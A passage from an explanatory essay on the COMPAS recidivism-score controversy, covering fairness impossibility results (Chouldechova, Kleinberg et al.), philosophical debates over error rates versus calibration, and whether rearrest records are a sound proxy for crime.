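But he was right when he told Larson that ProPublica had "never once defined exactly what you mean by 'bias'". The thread ends without a reply. In October, Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) wrote in the Washington Post that the technical argument between ProPublica and Northpointe came down to an ethical disagreement about what makes an algorithm fair.

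## How different base rates produce different error rates

Northpointe wanted the higher-risk label to be equally reliable for both races, while ProPublica wanted error rates to be the same for both. Several researchers showed in the autumn of 2016 that, outside a few special cases, no tool can do both when the groups have different base rates. Given the different base rates in Broward County, most of the racial gap in false positive rates there is what one would expect from a label that is about equally reliable for both races. But the same mathematical constraint applies to biased tools, so it doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased.

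### The identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sides' measures with one equation. One can derive it by writing the false positive rate as a product of three other fractions:

false positives / non-reoffenders = (reoffenders / non-reoffenders) × (false positives / true positives) × (true positives / reoffenders)

On the right, reoffenders and true positives each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel. Reoffenders divided by non-reoffenders is the odds of reoffending, which is p/(1 − p) for a base rate p. False positives divided by true positives is the number of wrong higher-risk labels for every right one, or (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. True positives divided by reoffenders is one minus the false negative rate (FNR). So:

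false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts give these values:

| | Odds of reoffending | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |
| Black divided by white | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, the odds differ and the middle factor does not. The false positive rates can then be equal only if the false negative rates differ. (The exception is a label that is never wrong, which makes the middle factor zero.)

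The bottom row breaks the ratio that ProPublica described as "almost twice" into factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants lowers the ratio a little.

The identity can also be used to check the data. Barenstein's correction lowers the overall base rate but barely changes the error rates, so the predictive value for all defendants must fall from 61 percent to about 52 percent.

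### Equal labels with unequal error rates

Even if COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both races, its false positive rates would differ. *Predicting Crime*, a chapter in the textbook *Elements of Data Science*, recomputes ProPublica's figures and gets a predictive value of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent for all defendants together. With those values for both groups, the product of the last two factors is (0.39/0.61) × 0.63, or 0.403. Multiplying this by each group's odds gives a false positive rate of 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

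The gap in false positive rates is then 16.5 points, compared with 21.4 in the real data. The 16.5-point figure depends on holding false negative rates equal, so it does not show that base rates caused three quarters of the disparity. One could instead hold the predictive value at 61 percent and the false positive rate at 32 percent for both groups. The false negative rate would then be 53 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, so Black reoffenders would be labelled low risk more often than white reoffenders. When base rates differ and predictive values are equal, at least one error rate must differ between the groups, but these conditions do not determine which one or which group it favours.

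If each risk label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, called ProPublica's disparity "mathematically guaranteed" under that condition. Among Black and white defendants together, 62 percent of those labelled higher risk reoffended, as did 32 percent of those labelled low risk. If these rates had applied exactly to each race, 65 percent of Black defendants would have had to be labelled higher risk to match their base rate of 51 percent, compared with only 25 percent of white defendants to match their base rate of 39 percent.

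The false positive rates would then have been 51 percent for Black defendants and 16 percent for white defendants, so bringing the labels closer to Northpointe's ideal would have widened the gap ProPublica found. The actual gap is narrower because Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label.

The base-rate argument is a strong reply to the claim that the error rates alone prove the score is defective, but it is weaker against the suspicion that something is wrong with COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in the same article that the tool might still be biased and that nobody could tell while the formula stayed secret.

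Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which 20 percent of defendants in each group reoffend and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. A malicious designer uses Black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent but gives every white defendant a risk of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out that the same pattern can arise without malicious intent, when risk actually varies more within one group than within the other.

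A base rate is also only a summary of a group, and COMPAS does not take it as an input. Its scores depend on factors such as age and prior arrests. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the racial odds ratio for a higher-risk label among people who did not reoffend fell from 2.6 to 1.7. Recorded differences between the groups therefore account for part of the gap. The rest is hard to interpret, for the same reasons as ProPublica's 45 percent.

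### What a designer could equalise

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the point that a tool can have equal predictive values and one equal error rate, provided the other error rate differs. *Fairness Metrics* adds that practitioners should look at the cost first. In Broward County the cost would have been considerable. The table leaves white defendants' results as they were and changes only the results for Black defendants:

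| Made equal | Left unequal | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value and false positive rate | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
| Predictive value and false negative rate | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
| Both error rates | Predictive value | 70% | 59% |

In the top row, the tool would give a low score to about 1,290 of the 1,901 Black reoffenders, compared with the 532 who actually received one. Chouldechova thought that giving up equal predictive values might be the best option in some cases, and noted that using a different cut-off for each group would do this. Allowing even a small difference in predictive values makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

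### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a label with two values. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, among the people given a score of v, a fraction v reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
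- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Perfect prediction means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, either all reoffend or none do. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also covers judges who estimate risks in their heads.

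The proof needs only some bookkeeping. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. (Ten people with a score of 0.3 have a total of 3, and three of them reoffend.) Call the average score of non-reoffenders x and that of reoffenders y. In a group with base rate p, the overall average score is (1 − p)x + py, and calibration makes this equal to p. Rearranging gives:

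x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among non-reoffenders (x) and the same average score among reoffenders (y). For Black defendants in Broward County, the equation is x = 1.059(1 − y), and for white defendants it is x = 0.649(1 − y). If reoffenders in both groups averaged 0.6, non-reoffenders would have to average 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants. The two equations agree only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the equations would be identical and the conflict would not arise.

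When the groups have equal base rates, giving everybody the base rate as a score always meets the conditions, but such a score is useless to a court. A more informative score that meets them may or may not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even determining whether one does is computationally hard if people with identical records must receive identical scores.

The two results require different things to be equal across groups. Balance concerns average scores, while error rates depend on a cut-off, so two groups can match on either without matching on the other. Calibration also covers every score, whereas Chouldechova assumes only that the higher-risk label is equally reliable across groups.

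As a result, her version has a wider exception. A tool that flagged only people who were certain to reoffend, and found half of the reoffenders in each group, would have a predictive value of 100 percent, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 50 percent, whatever the base rates. It would satisfy all her conditions without predicting perfectly. It would not satisfy calibration, because with Broward's base rates 35 percent of unflagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 25 percent of unflagged white defendants. No such tool exists for crime, so in practice the two results lead to the same conclusion.

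### The cost of race-specific thresholds

A court could equalize false positive rates by setting different risk thresholds for detaining Black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that, among rules that equalize these rates, this kind prevents the most violent crime for a given amount of detention. Their theorem assumes that the court knows each person's risk as well as the records allow. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule under the same assumption is a single threshold for everyone.

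The drawback comes from how the court would treat people whose risk falls between the two thresholds. If it detained white defendants at a risk of 10 percent or higher and Black defendants at 20 percent or higher, it would detain a white defendant with a 12 percent risk and release a Black defendant with an 18 percent risk.

To estimate the tradeoff, they took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and used rearrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. They trained their own model on the defendants' records, without race, rather than using the COMPAS scores. It ranked people slightly better than COMPAS's violence score (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). They set each rule to detain 30 percent of defendants, the share with a medium or high violence score. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and thresholds on 70 percent of the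 people and measuring the results on the rest.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means below the single threshold, so a court that cared only about safety would release these defendants. With equal false positive rates, a court that detained 300 of 1,000 defendants would hold about 42 low-risk defendants and release 42 riskier ones in their place. The 7 percent is a relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, not seven more crimes per hundred people.

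The single threshold also does harm, mostly to Black defendants. It would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who were not rearrested for violence, the rates would be 32 percent and 14 percent.

The 7 percent estimate assumes that the detention rate stays at 30 percent, so it should not be treated as a general measure of the effects of fairness. The researchers published it without a margin of error, and it leaves out the longer-term effects of detention. A county could also equalise the rates by releasing more Black defendants without detaining more white ones. That would put no additional low-risk people in jail, though it would probably lead to more crime by released defendants.

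### Near misses

Error rates don't need to match exactly, so it matters how large a difference the theorems allow. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version. If a score meets the three conditions to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or reoffenders' average score is at least 1 − f(ε). The function f(ε) is √ε times the larger of 1 and 3√ε + 0.75.

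For an error of 1 percent, f is 0.105. Broward County's base rates differ by 0.121, which is more than f, so reoffenders would need an average score of at least 0.895. COMPAS falls well short of that, since only 81 percent of defendants with the top score of 10 reoffended. For an error of 5 percent, f is 0.32, which is more than the difference in base rates, so the theorem rules out nothing in Broward.

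Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When they let each measure differ by up to 5 points between the groups, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Broward's base rates also allow a narrow range of such combinations. For example, a label could have predictive values of 64 percent for Black defendants and 59 for white defendants, false negative rates of 50 and 45, and false positive rates of 30 and 25.

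A table of results can be arithmetically possible even if no one could build a tool that produces it. Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for groups of people to flag that would meet all the limits, and often found them, mostly where base rates were similar or close to 50 percent. But their program used the known outcomes to choose whom to flag, and a questionnaire filled in at the jail may not contain enough information to pick out such a group. In the Broward example, the tool would also have to miss a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, the opposite of what COMPAS does.

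*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a more useful result for existing tools. It restates the impossibility as a constraint on the total size of the gaps in calibration and balance. For a score calibrated for the whole population, a weighted sum of these gaps equals the score's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the groups are distributed between reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0.

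One can apply their version for two-valued labels to ProPublica's counts. The labels have a mean squared error of 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3 percent of the reoffenders and 54.7 percent of the others, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total of 0.0263. The gaps in predictive value for the low-risk and higher-risk labels account for 0.0116, and the gaps in error rates account for 0.0147. If the predictive values had been equal, the gaps in error rates would have accounted for the whole total, producing the false positive rates of 51 and 16 percent.

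A more accurate score shrinks the total. Giving everyone the same score would produce a mean squared error of 0.249, and COMPAS's two labels reduce the total by only 9 percent from there. When Elzayn and Goldin trained their own models on the COMPAS data, adding more information about defendants reduced the total. Standard methods for correcting unfairness tended to narrow one gap, widen another and increase the total, because they made the predictions less accurate. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a small total can hide large disparities.

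They also showed that the impossibility does not always hold when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. In their example, the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, the score shows only whether that number is in the upper or lower half, and group membership depends only on the half. People with the same outcome then get the same score, and people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, even though the groups' overall averages differ. The example is idealized because the score always identifies the correct half.

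*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for making decisions with equal predictive values. It also shows that if the scores are miscalibrated by at most 3 points, for example, the predictive values will differ by at most 6. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that if base rates differ, a score that carries no information about group, either overall or within each outcome, cannot predict the outcome at all. For example, suppose a two-valued label marks 63 percent of reoffenders and 32 percent of non-reoffenders as higher risk in both groups. The group with the higher reoffending rate will then have a larger share of its members labeled higher risk. The two groups' shares can match only if reoffenders and non-reoffenders get the label at the same rate, in which case the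 label predicts nothing.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people adjust their behaviour to the consequences of a label, a designer can choose those consequences so that predictive values and error rates are both equal across groups. The consequences must then differ between the groups, so a bail court would have to treat Black and white defendants with the same label differently.

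## Whether unequal error rates show that a score is unfair

A predictor that applies the same rule to everyone can still produce unequal error rates, so unequal rates alone do not make a score unfair. They are still a reason to investigate the cause. COMPAS's defenders relied on calibration, but calibration does not guarantee fairness either, because a lender or a court can satisfy it while deliberately disadvantaging one group.

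### From the gap to the charge of bias

A defender of ProPublica could argue from the gap in false positive rates to bias like this:

1. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants got a higher-risk label.
2. Defendants who will not reoffend are alike in the respect that matters to a bail court.
3. A fair procedure gives people who are alike in that respect the same chance of a harmful mistake, whatever their race.
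4. The false positive rate measures that chance.

Nobody disputes the figures, and few people would reject the principle of equal chances. Critics object that these defendants are alike only in hindsight. The court has to go by the evidence of risk available at the hearing, and that evidence may have been very different for two people who both did not reoffend. Critics also deny that a group's error rate is any individual member's chance of being wrongly labelled.

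### How the spread of risk changes the false positive rate

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend heavily on how risk is distributed within a group. Suppose a court knows everyone's exact risk of reoffending and detains anyone whose risk is 50 percent or more. Each group has 100 people, and the last three columns show the results if the court had released everyone.

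| | Risk of 20% | Risk of 60% | Would not reoffend | Of these, detained | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 people | 50 people | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Group B | 80 people | 20 people | 72 | 8 | 11% |

The court treats people with the same risk the same way, whichever group they belong to. Group A's rate is three times as high only because more of its members have a risk of 60 percent.

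Economists call this problem infra-marginality. To test whether a court holds both groups to the same standard, one would compare the people at the margin, meaning the least risky person it detains in each group. But the false positive rate averages over everyone who did not reoffend, including people far from the cut-off.

The rate can even fall when a group's situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. In the example above, suppose this brings in another 100 people from group A, each with a 10 percent risk. The court releases them, and 90 do not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate drops from 33 percent to 13 percent (20 of 150), although the court still detains the same people and the police have arrested 100 more.

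A high false positive rate also does not mean that a tool has worse information about a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model of violent rearrest to the Broward data. It ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants (an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75), even though the false positive rate for Black defendants was much higher. They then degraded the Black defendants' scores by replacing the risks of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. With a detention threshold of 25 percent, the false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57. A court using those scores would have jailed fewer Black defendants who would not have been rearrested for a violent crime, but it would have chosen which Black defendants to jail little better than by guessing.

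These examples show that error rates can differ between groups even when people are treated equally. But a court that set a lower threshold for group A could produce the same kind of gap, so error rates alone cannot show whether COMPAS treated people equally.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) constructed a case in which error rates differ between two groups even though their base rates are equal. Each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

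In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
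| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, it violates every one except calibration. He concluded that none of the ten it violates is necessary for fairness. This conclusion is as much a problem for Northpointe as for ProPublica, because equal predictive value is one of the ten.

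*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replied that one can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to learn their chance of reoffending. A risk score relies instead on what similar people did. The paper argues that this conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet further conditions to be fair, which could include equal error rates. Hedden's coin example shows only that fairness does not always require equal error rates.

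That point about the logic is valid, but it is hard to see how equal error rates would correct the wrong, because the court would still be judging defendants of both races by other people's behaviour.

Hedden had also described a version without coins, in which a calibrated algorithm scores real people on any features and they are then sent to the two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is still not unfair to anyone because of their room. This version does use other people's data, so it avoids the objection.

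The room example has a different weakness. If thousands of people were assigned to rooms at random, the rooms would be nearly identical, and a gap of 21 points would practically never occur. A gap that large means that group membership is connected with the features behind the score. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, influences people's features and carries a history of oppression. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but argues that they do not in themselves make a score unfair.

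### Long's argument about complaints

Long (2020) denied in *Fairness in machine learning* that the false positive rate measures anyone's risk of a mistake. He imagined a teacher who marks papers from two course sections as A or B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, of which 2 and 4 are undeserved, so 20 percent of her Bs are wrong in each section. But 10 percent of the papers that deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40 percent in section 2.

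Filbert, who wrongly got a B in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. According to Long, the teacher would have marked the same paper by the same standard there, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Without such a reason, he can complain that she misjudged his paper, but not that she was unfair to his section.

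The teacher's grades are not fully calibrated, because an A is wrong 10 percent of the time in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40 percent of the time in section 2 (4 of 10). Correcting this does not weaken Long's argument. If an A were wrong 10 percent of the time in both sections, the false positive rate in section 2 would rise to about 49 percent.

Whether Long is right depends on what stays the same when Filbert changes section. If his paper stays the same, so does his grade. But a randomly chosen student who deserves an A is more likely to get one in section 1, where the papers that deserve As must look less like Bs to the teacher.

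The same goes for defendants. Changing only a defendant's race would not change her COMPAS score. But a defendant who knows only that she is Black and will not reoffend still has more reason to expect a wrong label than a white defendant in the same position, because she is more likely to have the arrests and questionnaire answers that raise a score. Long's argument answers a complaint about how the tool scored her record, but not one about how she came to have that record.

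He also considered a programme that uses COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would mean giving the money to fewer Black defendants. A defender of the criterion could restrict it to harmful errors, but the harmful errors here are false negatives, and COMPAS misses a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. Under the restricted criterion, the programme would therefore be unfair to white defendants.

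Bail courts do not know which defendants would reoffend, but Long suspects that the appeal of equal error rates comes from a case where the court does know and must still detain some people who would not reoffend. In that case, fairness would require a lottery with the same odds for both races.

### The complaint of a person wrongly flagged

Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that the point of due process is to prevent false accusations. She objected to living with "a 40% inaccurate result, that is skewed against a subordinated group". Andrew Gelman similarly said that even a correctly calibrated system "can be unfair to different groups".

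Citron's objection combines a complaint about inaccuracy with a complaint about skew. Calibration does not answer the first, because a calibrated tool can be equally unreliable for everyone. Long accepts that people may object to a calibrated tool if it exposes them to more error than necessary. But white defendants can make this complaint too. The coin and grade examples cast doubt only on the complaint about skew.

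Some critics of ProPublica's inference still thought that courts should not ignore the gap in error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, because the errors fall disproportionately on Black defendants, there is an obligation to explore other policies. They suggested replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, so that a false positive would not put anyone in jail. Long adds that jailing many harmless people from one community may do damage that grows with their number, which could justify a higher threshold for that group. Both arguments rest on the harm to the people detained, which would remain if the error rates were equal.

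In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave the fullest defence of error rates as a measure of fairness. She distinguishes what a court should believe from what it should do. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. Her belief is the same in both, but a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages. Equal predictive values concern belief, because they bear on how much confidence a judge should have in a label. Hellman thinks fairness is mainly about action, and so about how a procedure weighs one kind of error against the other.

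If juries convicted white defendants only when they had no reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, most people would call that discrimination. Hellman proposes looking for something similar in algorithms by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across racial groups. In Broward County this ratio was 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, as if releasing a dangerous person counted as a worse mistake when that person was Black.

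Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. A group's ratio also depends on who is in it, so it would change if the police arrested the first 100 people they met, even if the standard of proof stayed the same. Unequal ratios are therefore not unfair in themselves. She treats them as a reason to check the data, since arrests reflect policing as well as crime, and to ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving early raises the score, the court treats them worse because others already treated them badly.

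Her ratio is an unreliable warning sign, though. In the drug-arrest example, group A's ratio falls from 1.33 to 0.33 when the police arrest more of its members. Biased arrest records and bad schools would be just as troubling if the error rates were equal. The error counts are more useful for showing how many people are harmed.

### Calibrated scores that shut people out

Calibration fails a similar test. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without using race. In this version, with invented numbers, the bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is at most 10 percent. Applicants with a steady income default 5 percent of the time and those without one default 35 percent of the time, whatever their race. The north of the city has 80 white and 20 Black applicants, and 90 percent of each race have a steady income. The south has 20 white and 80 Black applicants,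 and 50 percent of each race have a steady income.

| Information the bank uses | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Neighbourhood only | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

If the bank ignores income, everyone in the north gets a risk score of 8 percent and everyone in the south gets 20 percent. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, because Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often. But the bank now turns away 40 Black and 10 white applicants in the south who have a steady income, even though lending to them would be profitable. The method closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, and a careless designer could produce the same result unintentionally by leaving out income.

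A court can do this too, as the previous section's example of a malicious designer showed. Calibration across groups does not require a high score to mean a high risk. A tool that gave 10 to the lowest-risk defendants and 1 to the highest-risk would still be calibrated across groups if each score corresponded to the same reoffending rate in both races.

Calibration is therefore not sufficient for fairness, as both Hedden and Long accept. COMPAS has a nearly equal AUC for Black and white defendants, which is some evidence that it distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people about as well within one race as within the other. But the AUC cannot show whether the score leaves out information that would have kept more harmless people of either race out of jail.

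### Whether a fair score must be calibrated

The argument for requiring calibration is that an uncalibrated score can create a double standard. In Long's hypothetical example, 80 percent of white defendants with a score of 8 are rearrested, compared with 60 percent of Black defendants with that score, and a court detains everyone who scores 8 or higher. A Black defendant with an 8 then has a 40 percent chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20 percent for a white defendant with the same score. The effect is the same as if the court had used accurate scores but set a lower threshold for Black defendants.

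The unfairness in this example depends on the direction of the error. Hellman makes a similar point with an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on whether its mistakes raise or lower their grades. COMPAS is slightly miscalibrated by race, but the error favours Black defendants, so they could not use Long's argument against it.

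Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputed the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. In her example, 80 percent of both white and Black people with a score of 8 have the predicted outcome, so the score is calibrated by race. But the figure is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. For Emily, a white woman of 20, the score could mean 80 percent if she is classed as white, 67.5 percent if classed as a woman, or 70 percent if classed as a white woman of 20. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu thinks that cases like Hedden's hide it because the people in them are grouped only by room.

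COMPAS has this problem. In the Broward data, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the rate at that score was below 50 percent for women and above 60 percent for men, and that women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. So calibration by race does not establish how likely a particular Black woman with a 7 is to reoffend. A designer cannot solve this by calibrating the score for every possible group, because only a perfect predictor could meet that standard. For any tool that makes mistakes, one can define a group consisting of the people it got wrong.

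Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration by race guarantees fair treatment of individuals. It is less effective against Long's narrower claim that a score should not systematically overstate the risk of one race.

Calibration can also require using group membership. Hedden describes a variant in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30 percent chance. Calibrated scores then have to be based on the room, and Hedden would rather use the room than give up calibration. Wisconsin made a similar choice about sex when it adopted separate risk tools for men and women, which its Supreme Court approved in 2016 because separating them improved accuracy.

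People often judge hiring differently from sentencing. An employer who gives an exam result the same weight for everyone seems fair, even if the result predicts men's and women's performance slightly differently. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* turns this into a trilemma of claims that cannot all be true: a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing, it is not unfair in job markets, and the two settings do not differ in this respect. The chapter argues for bringing views about algorithms into line with views about ordinary job discrimination, but is more tentative about which claim to drop.

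The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a requirement weaker than calibration, called base rate tracking: the difference between two groups' average scores must match the difference between their base rates. This would rule out the tool with reversed scores if the base rates differed, but not the bank, whose average scores match the default rates of both races. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking still conflicts with equal error rates outside trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another weakened form of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with them.

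### What "biased" could mean

The Broward evidence supports the charge in ProPublica's subheading in some senses of the word "biased" and not in others.

| Meaning of "biased against blacks" | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Black defendants who do not reoffend get a higher-risk label more often than white ones | Yes |
| Black defendants are rearrested less often than white defendants with the same score | No, they are rearrested slightly more often |
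| The score ignores information that would have lowered harmless Black defendants' scores | Unknown while the formula and many of the inputs are secret |
| The error rates give a reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice | Yes, but a suspicion is not a finding |

Long recommends keeping the word "bias" for miscalibration and inappropriate thresholds, because almost every predictor has unequal error rates for some pair of groups. By that standard, COMPAS was not shown to be biased against Black defendants, but it was biased against women, whose risk it overstated. ProPublica's headline is correct if "bias" means unequal error rates, which are a real difference in who bears the tool's mistakes. Concluding that the scores are unfair requires assuming that a fair tool would equalise those rates, and the coin and grade examples are good reasons to reject that assumption.

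The calibration finding is also limited because it concerns rearrest, while a judge wants to know about crime. Long points out that if police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for rearrest and still overstate the risk that a Black defendant will commit a crime.

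## What rearrest records can and cannot show

The Broward records list new arrests and charges, which both sides treated as showing who had committed another crime. The evidence suggests that police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones for drug and traffic offences, but probably not for violent crime. ProPublica also made a mistake in building its two-year file. Correcting the mistake does not change the gap in false positive rates, but it lowers the predictive values of the higher-risk label and widens the racial gap between them.

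### Calibrated on arrests, wrong about crime

Northpointe's 2009 validation study defined recidivism as a fingerprintable arrest with a charge and a court filing. ProPublica adapted that definition, and ProPublica's critics then reused its data. Flores and colleagues wrote that rearrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", but they attributed the racial difference in average scores mainly to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which assumes that police catch reoffenders of both races equally often.

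In an invented example, police arrest 90 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 60 percent of those in group B, and they never arrest anyone who has not reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low label, rearrested | 18 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Low label, reoffended | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Higher-risk label, rearrested | 54 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Higher-risk label, reoffended | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

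An auditor who has only the arrest records will find nothing wrong, because in those records the labels are calibrated and both groups have the same base rate and error rates. But people in group A with a higher-risk label reoffend much less often than people in group B with the same label, so a court that treats them alike overstates group A's risk relative to group B's. The false positive rate is 36 percent in both groups when measured on arrests, but when measured on actual offences it is 33 percent in group A (40 of 120) and 12.5 percent in group B (10 of 80).

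A real score could easily end up like this, because COMPAS counts prior arrests. People whom the police watch closely collect more arrests both before and after they are scored, so their high scores appear accurate. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She recalled that three past arrests suggested serious trouble if a man was white but meant little if he was Black, because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time.

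Even a small difference in arrest rates could matter in Broward County. If Black reoffenders were 6.5 percent more likely than white reoffenders to be arrested, that alone would account for the gap in predictive values (63.0 against 59.1 percent), and Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk would actually reoffend at the same rate. With any larger difference, the label would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Among people with low scores, the difference would have to exceed 21 percent for this to happen.

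### Which offences lead to arrest

Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the number of recorded offences depends heavily on whom the police stop and search. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites "ample evidence" that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. These offences matter for the general recidivism score because most reoffenders in ProPublica's data had no new violent charge.

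Many researchers had assumed that arrests for violent crime were close to unbiased. Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
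|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

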